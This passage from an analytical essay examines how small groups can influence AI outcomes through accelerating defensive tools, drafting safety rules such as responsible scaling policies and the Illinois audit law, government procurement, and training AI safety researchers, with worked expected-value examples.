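Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, applies the accelerating half of this strategy to AI. It recommends speeding up the development of tools that help people understand what is coming, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, and tools that help them coordinate, such as systems for negotiating or verifying a treaty. It recommends the same for tools that address specific dangers, such as software that screens orders for synthetic DNA or automates research on AI safety.

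A small actor can more easily speed up a technology than slow it down. Delaying a technology requires nearly everyone who could build it to hold back, but a single group can build a useful tool without anyone's permission. Sandberg makes the same point about funders. If nine wrongly reject a good project, the tenth can still pay for it.

Forethought finds it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades, because the market will supply most valuable ones soon after they become possible. For the most obviously profitable applications, the gain may be only weeks or months. For those that are harder to think of or to charge for, it could be many months or even years. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects each gained a decade or more, but they used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

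Forethought argues that small gains can matter because AI is changing so fast. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, six months makes almost a threefold difference. A short acceleration might also put a protective capability ahead of the danger it protects against. Forethought names four ways to achieve one:

- Collect data and write tests. A set of documented mistakes in past decisions could help developers train a model to warn people about similar ones, and a good test gives them something to aim at.
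- Build scaffolding around existing models and train them further for the task.
- Persuade AI companies and governments to spend computing power on the application, which will matter more as AI does more of the research.
- Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a confusing interface, a lack of trust or an institution that isn't ready to use the tool.

A small actor has the means to collect data and prepare institutions, and both remain useful when models change. Scaffolding loses its value soonest. Others control most computing power, so a small actor can influence its use only by persuasion. Forethought suggests that around 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on such tools. It gives no calculation for this figure, and whether the work deserves so much effort depends on how much it is worth to have the tools a few months earlier.

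### Ordinary times and critical periods

In ordinary times, that is easy to work out. Let t₁ be the date when the tool arrives with the small actor's work and t₂ the date when it would have arrived anyway, so that t₂ − t₁ is the counterfactual lag. If the tool produces a benefit of b per year, then:

gain = b × (t₂ − t₁)

If a forecasting tool is worth $2 million a year to its users, getting it six months earlier gains them $1 million, regardless of which six months those are.

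In a critical period the date matters. Suppose that a danger will arrive once, at an unknown time T, and that having the tool in use at that moment lowers the probability of disaster by r. If the danger comes before t₁, the tool is too late either way. If it comes after t₂, people would have had the tool anyway. The small actor's work helps only if the danger falls in between:

gain = r × P(t₁ ≤ T < t₂)

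Suppose a tool arrives in month 18 instead of month 24, and the danger is equally likely to come in any of 48 months. The chance that it comes during the six months gained is 12.5%. If having the tool by then cuts the risk of disaster by one percentage point, the earlier arrival reduces the overall risk by 0.125 points. On average, 800 such projects would prevent one disaster.

If the disaster would cost $100 billion, each project is worth $125 million, compared with $1 million for six months of ordinary use. This shows why people who expect a critical period care so much about a few months. But the difference comes entirely from two invented numbers, the size of the disaster and the tool's effect on its probability, and nobody has measured that effect for any of the tools Forethought describes.

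Some dangers build up steadily over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls these state risks, and distinguishes them from step risks, which come with a transition such as the introduction of a new technology. The formula for ordinary times also works for a state risk. If a tool for diplomats halved a 0.2% yearly risk of accidental war, having it six months early would lower the total risk by 0.05 percentage points, whenever those months fell.

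### When the gain disappears

The table changes one assumption of the critical-period example at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance that the gap catches the danger | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| The danger can come only in months 13 to 30 | 33% | 0.33 |
| The danger is equally likely in any of 120 months | 5% | 0.05 |
| There is an even chance that the danger never comes | 6.25% | 0.063 |
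| The early version works only half as well | 12.5% | 0.063 |
| Others would have had the tool in month 19 | 2.1% | 0.021 |
| The danger cannot come before month 24 | 0% | 0 |
| Users will not be ready before month 24 | 0% | 0 |

An earlier arrival can still help when adoption is slow. If users take a year to start using the tool whenever it appears, the gap moves to months 30 to 36, and the danger still has a 12.5% chance of falling within it. The gain is lost only if users would start on the same date whether the tool arrived early or late.

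Premise 4 also matters less here than in ordinary times. Suppose a general model makes the tool obsolete in month 24 and protects people equally well. The project loses nothing, because its whole gain came from the six months before that. Forethought applies this argument to scaffolding that the next generation of models will replace. The argument does not apply if the replacement is an agent that ignores the danger, because people then lose the protection from month 24.

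### Getting ready before the model exists

A sceptic can object that the gap will be close to zero because everyone is waiting for the same general models. If today's models can't summarise a treaty negotiation reliably, no small team can sell a tool that does. Once a model can, a hundred teams may build such a tool within a month.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accept much of this. Investors may already be funding the best opportunities, or may withdraw when a charity steps in. Automation may later let anyone repeat the charity's work for almost nothing. Forethought replies that markets can take a year or two to adjust. It adds that a funder can choose work that pays badly or that AI will be slow to automate, such as work needing human participants or biological experiments.

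A useful tool also needs more than a good model. Suppose the necessary model arrives in month 15. Most teams then need nine months to collect test cases, connect the tool to their clients' records and get approval, so they finish in month 24. A group that did most of this work beforehand needs only three months and finishes in month 18. It has gained all six months of the example, even though the model arrived no earlier. But if the other teams also needed only three months, the preparation would have gained nothing.

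People can prepare for a technology that does not exist yet, at least when they can see the danger clearly. A large enough quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, so, as Sandberg describes, America's National Security Agency, Google and others are working on encryption that would withstand one. But those are powerful organisations working on a well-defined problem. It is much less obvious how a town council should prepare for a model that might improve its debates.

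### A head start in 2026

Even a well-prepared tool achieves nothing if people cannot act on its findings. Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows the scale of this problem. On 7 April 2026, the project began giving roughly 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security flaws in software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar models. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. They were now finding flaws faster than they could check, report and repair them. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

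Repairs have lagged far behind findings. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which 202 had been fixed. Two months later, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they received did not describe vulnerabilities.

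The results look better for organisations with engineers to spare. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to check its Firefox browser and repaired 271 flaws in a single version, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes must therefore leave out some repairs. We cannot tell from these figures how many attacks the project prevented. Anthropic also has an interest in making the project look successful, and VulnCheck sells its own information about vulnerabilities.

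Only 7,349 of the findings were public by November, and the 217 fixes amount to about 3% of those. If a tool in the critical-period example had its effect in 3% of cases, the gain would fall from 0.125 points to about 0.004. The true share for Glasswing is probably higher, given Mozilla's repairs, but the calculation shows how much of a head start people can lose after the AI's work is finished.

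Glasswing is a frontier laboratory's project, so it provides little evidence about whether a small actor can create a head start. But it suggests how a small actor might make someone else's head start more valuable. The scarce part was checking and repairing flaws, and a funder could pay maintainers to do that without having a model of its own.

### When the work brings the danger closer

Work on tools may also speed up the agents that create the danger, as training an assistant to ask better questions probably would. Suppose that building the tool brings the danger forward by s months. In the 48-month example, the gain becomes:

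gain = r × (6 − s) / 48

If s is 1, the gain falls from 0.125 points to 0.104. If s is 6, the project has brought the danger forward by as much as the tool, so the gain is zero.

The full loss is larger because everyone else preparing for the danger also loses time. If each month of their work lowers the risk by 0.1 points, losing one month leaves a net gain of only 0.004 points. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that AI safety research has diminishing returns, in which case a month lost later would raise the risk by less.

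But a small group is unlikely to bring the danger forward by a whole month. In the earlier example of 10,000 engineers automating office work, twenty more would bring automation forward by less than four days, which would cancel about 0.015 points, or roughly an eighth, of the gain. Even this estimate assumes that all their work helps agents as much as full-time work on agents would. It would be far too low, though, if they discovered a training method that every laboratory then copied.

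Forethought reaches a similar conclusion for tools far from the main work on AI, such as negotiation software. These tools might attract investment by adding to the excitement about AI, but they also draw talented people away from other AI projects, so the net effect is probably very small. Forethought is more concerned about tools that automate research, because advances there may carry over to other fields. It recommends weighing the benefit of having such a tool early against the preparation time lost.

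A tool can also help the wrong people. Forethought warns that software for coordination could enable a small clique to seize or keep power. Sandberg describes how hard such effects can be to foresee. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors let him publish his work because they saw no reason to keep it secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks differential development works less well for general-purpose technologies because their effects are hard to predict. A narrow tool is easier to judge than a general model, but a negotiation tool will still help anyone who negotiates, whatever their aims.

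### Acting without knowing the date

Nobody knows when the critical period will come, or whether it has already begun. The critical-period formula can handle some of this uncertainty, since it requires only a probability for each month. But the less people know, the more months they have to spread that probability over, and the less of it falls in any six-month period. Spreading it over ten years instead of four cut the gain from 0.125 points to 0.05.

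Expert advice may not help much in predicting when a technology will become practical. Gwern describes how researchers worked on virtual reality for decades while screens, sensors and batteries were too expensive, a problem their own projects could not solve. Few had any reason to tell a funder to wait 20 years. But waiting can also be a mistake. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said somebody could have built his device in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention.

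Gwern suggests treating an early prototype as a way to gain the option of building the full technology later. Charles Babbage tried to build a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, when the available parts were too slow and bulky. He would have done better to show that such a machine was possible and useful, and that its parts were the obstacle. Governments could then have looked for better parts, and somebody could have built the computer as soon as they existed. A prototype of a deliberation tool might similarly show a funder whether the obstacle is the model, the data or the council's rules.

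Preparation can even make the arrival date irrelevant if the same model creates both the danger and the defence. Suppose a new model lets criminals run convincing frauds on a large scale after four months of setup. Builders starting from nothing need nine months to turn the model into a defence, while a prepared group needs three. The prepared group is ready in time whether the model arrives next spring or in five years. If its tool cuts the risk by one point, preparation gains that full point, eight times the gain in the original example. But if the criminals need only two months, the prepared group is too late, and if they need ten, the unprepared builders are also in time.

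The group then has to guess how fast attackers will move, which may be easier than guessing the date of a future model. It also has to survive until the model arrives. A team that costs $500,000 a year will spend $3 million over a six-year wait, and by then some of its preparations may be out of date. It can reduce that risk by choosing work that is useful in the meantime, such as test cases that help people decide which of today's models to trust.

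## Regulation and procurement: when a small group's work binds everyone

A small group's preparations can outlast any head start if a government turns them into a rule. A rule that binds every competitor also weakens premise 2, the sceptics' argument from competition. A nonprofit with a dozen employees may be able to draft such a rule.

### Two companies, before and after a rule

Suppose two companies handle insurance claims. Each can have a person decide every claim with the help of software, or leave the decisions to an AI agent. The table gives their invented yearly profits in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

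| Without a rule | B keeps people in charge | B uses an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| A uses an agent | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

Whatever B does, A earns $4 million more by using an agent, and the same is true of B. So both use agents and each earn $8 million, although each would earn $10 million if both kept people in charge. Profits might fall because the companies pass their savings on in lower prices and then share the cost of the agents' mistakes. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company can escape it alone, because the first to bring people back would earn $4 million instead of $8 million.

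Now suppose a law requires a person to decide each claim and fines a company $6 million a year for using an agent instead.

| With the rule | B keeps people in charge | B uses an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 10, 10 | 4, 8 |
| A uses an agent | 8, 4 | 2, 2 |

Each company now earns $2 million more by keeping people in charge, whatever the other does. This assumes that regulators always catch offenders. If they catch an offender with probability q and the fine is F, the rule works only if

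q × F > 4

because $4 million is what a company gains by switching to an agent. If regulators catch offenders half the time, a $6 million fine costs only $3 million on average, and both companies go back to agents.

The companies in this example would welcome the law. But if both could earn $12 million with agents, the law would cost each of them $2 million, and they would lobby against it together. Barnett and colleagues would presumably expect this in most industries, since they think agents can do far more than people with tools. A legislature could still pass the law for the claimants' sake, but the whole industry would oppose it.

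### From a nonprofit's proposal to law

The best-documented case of a small organisation's work leading to a binding text begins with METR. In 2023 METR, then a team called ARC Evals within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposed that AI companies adopt responsible scaling policies, which it explained in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a company decides in advance which dangerous capabilities its protections could not handle, and tests its models for them. If a model reaches one before the protections improve, the company pauses until they do. For example, a company whose model could guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon should not develop more such models until it can prevent them from being stolen.

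The idea took about two years to reach the statute book:

- **September 2023.** Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September, a week before METR's explanation. In November, Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, credited the Alignment Research Center with first suggesting these policies. Anthropic did much of the detailed work itself. Amodei spent 10% to 20% of his time on its policy for three months, and a co-founder spent half of theirs.
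- **October 2023.** The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) put "responsible capability scaling" first in a list of nine safety processes. It included thresholds, protections to match them and preparations to pause.
- **May 2024.** Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
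- **November 2024.** The EU's AI Act had come into force in August but left the details for general models to a code of practice. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) included a safety framework and suggested "if-then" requirements: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. Amodei had described Anthropic's policy in the same terms a year earlier.
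- **July 2025.** The EU published the final code. Companies need not sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.
- **September 2025.** California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

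METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) prints clauses from the EU code and SB 53 beside the companies' policies. The EU code calls for a company to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. SB 53 calls for a company to state the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Both provisions resemble the limits METR proposed in 2023.

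California's SB 53 leaves out the most demanding part of METR's proposal. It lets each company set its own thresholds and does not require a pause when a model crosses one. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic had called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

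METR had foreseen the pressure behind that decision. In 2023 it worried that cautious companies would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue once it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. METR never expected voluntary policies to be enough and hoped they would serve as practice for regulation.

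### Would officials have found the idea anyway?

Officials took up responsible scaling quickly. The safety commitments that leading companies made in July 2023 did not cover it. By the end of September, a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary had both discussed it in public. In October, the UK government put it first on its list of nine processes, six of which the July commitments had covered.

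The EU's drafters were also short of time. They began in October 2024 and were supposed to finish by May 2025. The chairs wrote that they had not had time to prepare detailed proposals for the first draft. The Act also required them to take international approaches into account. Drafters in that position are likely to use existing material, and by then several companies had published policies.

Officials did have other sources. The UK government said it had drawn on research institutes, companies and civil society, and the EU consultation had received nearly 430 submissions by the time of the first draft. The idea of matching protections to levels of danger is also much older than METR. Anthropic modelled its levels on the ones laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes.

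The closest alternative source had ties to METR. In May 2023, a group led by researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that companies test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide training and release. Christiano co-wrote that proposal, and METR credits him with much of the thinking behind its own. Two other co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, were later among the nine people who led the drafting of the EU's final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A small network of people thus supplied much of the content, and they might have supplied something similar without METR.

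So METR probably brought the rules forward and influenced their form, but rules for powerful models might well have come without it. They could have taken a different form. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing and credit, which covers systems based on how people use them. Without a ready-made plan for policing dangerous capabilities, other legislatures might also have focused on uses.

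Other small groups took part in the European process, as METR's allies did, but their concerns were becoming optional while the safety framework stayed. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaigners protested that the third draft had moved risks to fundamental rights, and risks from sexual images of children, into a voluntary appendix.

### The yearly audits in Illinois

A nonprofit worked on a single clause of Illinois Senate Bill 315. Legislators modelled the bill on California and New York laws but added a yearly audit by an outside firm. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply.

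The nonprofit Secure AI, which had also co-sponsored California's SB 53, supported the audit requirement. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, according to Capitol News Illinois. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Another industry representative told Cities 92.9 that no American company had a credential for auditing frontier models. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits.

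CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who may audit, what an audit should include and how to protect trade secrets. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

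California's legislature had already passed a bill with yearly audits in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Secure AI's likely contribution was to help the audit clause survive and make it workable. If the clause would have had a 60% chance of passing without Secure AI and had a 75% chance with it, the nonprofit's expected impact would be 15% of the clause's value. That may still be a great deal, because the clause covers every company large enough to matter.

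In the insurance example, an audit raises q, the chance of catching an offender. Illinois needs a high q because its fines are small. The maximum is $3 million per violation, which OpenAI earns in about 23 minutes at its reported revenue of nearly $70 billion a year. A company could commit several violations, and it might lose customers after a public finding, but the fine alone will rarely outweigh a commercial advantage.

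### How much was in force by late 2026

Some of these rules had not taken effect by late 2026. The dates for Illinois come from the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, and those for the EU's code from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Rule | Signed or published | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general models | Code published July 2025 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
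| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Ban on false safety statements from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The state laws reach well beyond the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market.

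Legislation is slow compared with AI progress. In the 35 months between METR's proposal and the start of EU enforcement, METR's time horizon for the best models rose from minutes to about a working week. A rule about safety frameworks can stay current because companies update the frameworks, but one that named particular tools or tests might be out of date before it took effect.

### What large companies will accept

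A sceptic can reply that small groups succeed only when large companies let them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. They may have done so because the rule would also bind their competitors, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because it would burden them little. Some evidence supports the second explanation. METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so SB 53 partly required what they already did. The Illinois amendments also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits.

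But the audits are a new cost, and they bind a company that might later prefer to keep its failures quiet. METR found that only eight of the twelve policies included conditions for halting development, so companies were not converging on strict rules by themselves. The largest laboratories also cannot easily use these laws against small competitors, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Small builders of augmentation tools are far below both limits.

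Voluntary promises bind less. Sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Ten of them were on METR's list in December 2025, but IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and three others were not. In the insurance example, a promise changes a company's choice only if breaking it would cost more than $4 million in lost trust. Concern about losing trust may have changed the choice of some of the ten, though several had published their policies before Seoul or might have done so anyway.

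The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has the same weakness, because no court can enforce its terms on internal controls and outside auditors. Under the accord, a company could drop an audit without paying a fine, whereas doing so in Illinois would break the law from 2028. The accord could still prepare the way for regulation, much as METR hoped its scaling policies would. If the companies hire auditors and agree on what to examine, they will find it harder to tell a legislature that nobody can do such audits.

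Congress could also override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal them. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar. If Congress does act, it could extend the audit clause to the whole country or undo the work of several nonprofits.

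### Governments as customers

A government can also set conditions when it buys AI, without passing a law. These conditions bind only companies that want the contract, and a company will accept them only if the contract is worth more than the cost of complying. This gives governments limited influence over the largest laboratories. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For OpenAI, $200 million is about 0.3% of its reported yearly revenue in September 2026.

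Government purchasing can also favour large companies. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered US federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1, a price no small company can beat. In April, the White House budget office had told agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, for instance by making sure they could move their data. Such a rule helps a small company more than a discount would, because an agency that can leave a large supplier could become its customer.

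A government's conditions as a buyer can also work against human control, by making it more expensive for a company to insist on it. In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company went to court.

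In November 2025 the British government tried to create a market by promising to spend up to £100 million on AI chips from British startups if the chips performed well enough. Such a promise gives a young company a reason to build before it has customers, as the space programme did for solar panels. Augmentation tools would need much less money. A small group could write and publish a test for a deliberation tool, and a promise to spend £2 million on a tool that passed would cover copies for 200 councils at £10,000 each.

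Governments also pay for evaluation. In March 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute opened a £5 million fund for outside research, with grants of up to £200,000. Donors have more to offer. They committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk report, and one of its staff helped test OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. The audits in Illinois may create steadier demand for such work, because the companies will have to buy them every year.

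### Rules that keep people in charge

Most of these rules concern safety procedures and treat tools and agents alike. A laboratory can publish a framework, pass its audit and still build agents that replace every clerk in an insurance company. The rules may slow agents slightly, since some companies test whether their models can replicate or do AI research without help, and dangerous agents are likely to cause more incidents that a company must report. But that alone does not make a safety law a success for a small actor whose aim is augmentation.

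A few rules directly favour augmentation. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and override AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, although the EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software alone deny a treatment as medically unnecessary, so a doctor or another qualified professional has to decide. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions, but licensed therapists may still use it for supporting work such as keeping notes.

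Like the rule in the insurance example, these laws prevent competitors from gaining customers by leaving out the professional. Associations of doctors and social workers backed the two state laws. Their members want to stay in charge of their work and already have an organisation to campaign for them. People who would benefit from better forecasting or deliberation tools are harder to organise, so a small group that wants similar rules for those tools would probably need to ally with a membership organisation.

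A law can require a doctor to review an insurer's recommendations without ensuring that the doctor exercises judgement. An insurer could give one doctor 500 recommendations a day and a button to approve them all. The law would then protect the doctor's job without creating any demand for tools that help the doctor think. A regulator could test whether doctors were exercising judgement by inserting known mistakes among the recommendations. If doctors caught 15 of 100 such mistakes with one tool and 70 with another, the regulator could require a minimum of 60. Insurers would then need the better tool, or something as good, to stay in business. Somebody would first have to design the test and show that it works in real offices, and a small group could do this long before any legislature asked for it.

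## Talent: training people and where they go

A small group can draft a clause or design a test only if it has someone who knows how. Drago argues that skilled people are scarcer than money in AI. If so, a funder that trains or attracts them can have far more effect than you would expect from its budget.

Suppose investors have $1 billion for augmentation tools, and each project costs $5 million and needs a leader with rare skills. The money would pay for 200 projects, but if only 50 such leaders exist, $750 million goes unspent. Another $5 million from a charity would not fund any more projects. If the charity spent $200,000 on training one more leader, investors could spend another $5 million on a 51st project. This holds only while leaders are scarcer than funding, and only if the new leader goes on to build tools.

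### What Meta's offers show

Drago's main evidence is Meta's billion-dollar offer to a single researcher. The researcher refused, and Meta reportedly had to add $500 million. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* describes what is probably the same case, a $1.5 billion package for Thinking Machines co-founder Andrew Tulloch, who declined at first and later accepted.

An offer of this size reflects Meta's budget as well as Tulloch's rarity. If a company spends $50 billion on computing and one researcher makes that computing 1% more productive, the company gains $500 million. The same researcher could save a nonprofit with a $2 million budget far less. The offers also show how easily a rich company can hire staff away from a smaller one, in this case one that wants AI to work alongside people.

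Ordinary researchers seem to be in good supply. MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research, pairs newcomers with mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and some fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months. In the winter of 2023–24 it accepted 15% of 429 applicants, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. By summer 2026, it had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places, or about 18 per place.

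Mentors are harder to find. In the winter programme, 74% of mentors who answered a survey said that mentoring took time from projects they were already working on, and the programme's budget doesn't account for that time.

### What the surveys can and cannot tell

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of roughly 157 (46%) replied. According to the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 49% of those who replied were working or interning on keeping AI systems safe and under control, and another 29% were doing such research independently, which makes about 56 people in total. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if nobody who didn't reply was in the field, to 90%, if all of them were.

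When asked about their publications, 78% of alumni said that these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But someone who thinks she had an 80% chance of publishing anyway can truthfully answer "possibly". And 30% of alumni would have come without a stipend, which suggests they were keen enough to look for another way into the field.

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows more directly what they would most likely be doing that winter if the program did not exist. About 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% with one. Another 21% would have worked for a technology company outside the field, and 13% would have taken classes. So up to 37% would have been doing similar research anyway. But the question covered only that winter. A fellow who would have worked at a technology company might have entered the field a year later, and one who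 would have done research alone might have quit the field.

MATS publishes more than most programmes. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, since selectors can hardly tell them apart. Most programmes already have the application scores, and researchers could use public profiles to check who was working in the field 18 months later.

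A single programme would probably have too few people for a reliable comparison between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose 60% of 60 fellows end up in the field, compared with 45% of 60 near misses. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 33 percentage points, so the programme might have had no effect. With 300 people in each group, pooled from several programmes, the interval at the same rates would run from about 7 to 23 points.

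Some programme staff object that most of the benefit comes from a few outstanding fellows, who are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters answers that outstanding people are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. Ryan Kidd of MATS is wary of experiments because he thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away and that mentors, who are volunteers, will not accept fellows chosen by lottery. His objection to a lottery is reasonable, but Thomas-Walters's design uses past decisions and would not change who gets in. A funder could make such a study a condition of the next grant.

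### The cost of one more researcher

Let C be the cost per participant, a the share of participants who work in the field afterwards, and w the share of those who would have entered it anyway. Then:

cost per additional researcher = C / (a × (1 − w))

Only one of the 17 programmes publishes a full cost per outcome, so C is a guess. MATS fellows received $30 an hour in 2023–24, so twelve full-time weeks cost $14,400 per fellow in stipends alone. Housing, offices, computing and staff add to that. The table uses assumed values of $50,000 for C and 60% for a, which is near the middle of the range from the alumni survey.

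| Share who would have entered anyway (w) | Additional researchers per 100 participants | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | $83,000 |
| 50% | 30 | $167,000 |
| 80% | 12 | $417,000 |
| 95% | 3 | $1.7 million |

The cost of an additional researcher varies twentyfold depending on the share of jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled, which nobody has measured. If that share is half, every cost in the table doubles.

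A programme also adds research time by getting people into the field faster, which Kidd says is MATS's main aim. Suppose w is 80%, the 12 additional researchers each stay for five years, and the 48 who would have come anyway each start six months early. Counting the early starts raises the research added by the $5 million programme from 60 years to 84, and lowers the cost per year from about $83,000 to $60,000.

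Jobs may not grow as fast as the supply of graduates. Weronika Żurek, whose review of talent shortages Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. MATS estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers in the winter of 2023–24. Żurek thinks the field lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and a 12-week course does not train people for those roles. A funder might therefore do more by paying for an experienced researcher's time than by adding another 20 fellows.

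All these figures come from AI safety. The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship for augmentation tools is a closer example of niche steering, and its value depends on the same unknown, w.

### From small groups to laboratories and back

People trained by a small organisation often leave for a larger one. One MATS alumnus planned to pause a PhD to join Anthropic, and another was working on AI policy in the US government. Others start their own groups. A respondent to the alumni survey said Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS.

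Counting how many trainees go to each kind of employer is hard. In MATS's 2025 survey of 123 alumni, 94% of the 18 people in the results for the newest cohort were listed at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier laboratories, so the categories must overlap or the figures must contain a mistake. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

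People have both left and joined Thinking Machines. After Tulloch's departure, two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with the researcher Sam Schoenholz, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Yet the company grew from about 30 employees to 120 in a year. A source close to it told Axios, for *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026), that it had hired more people from top laboratories than it had lost to rivals. By July, Drago himself had signed a public statement as an employee of Thinking Machines, which is much richer than the small company he left but shares his aim.

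### Norms or labour

Optimists think that people who join frontier laboratories bring their concerns with them and influence decisions there, while critics think they mainly add to the laboratories' skilled workforce. A safety researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. People in the field still disagree about whether training on human feedback has made the world safer.

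The 2024 survey shows how respondents see their work rather than its effects. Only 1.4% said they were working on making AI more capable, which appears to favour the optimists, but people on laboratories' safety teams generally chose the safety category. To judge their effect, an evaluator would have to know what a laboratory did differently because they were there, for example whether it delayed a release after one of them found a fault.

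The critics' concern is stronger for augmentation, because a fellow who learns to build deliberation tools may then join a laboratory and train agents to negotiate. The fellow's funder will then have subsidised automation instead of augmentation, unless the fellow can persuade the laboratory to keep people in charge of the negotiation.

### The employees' letter

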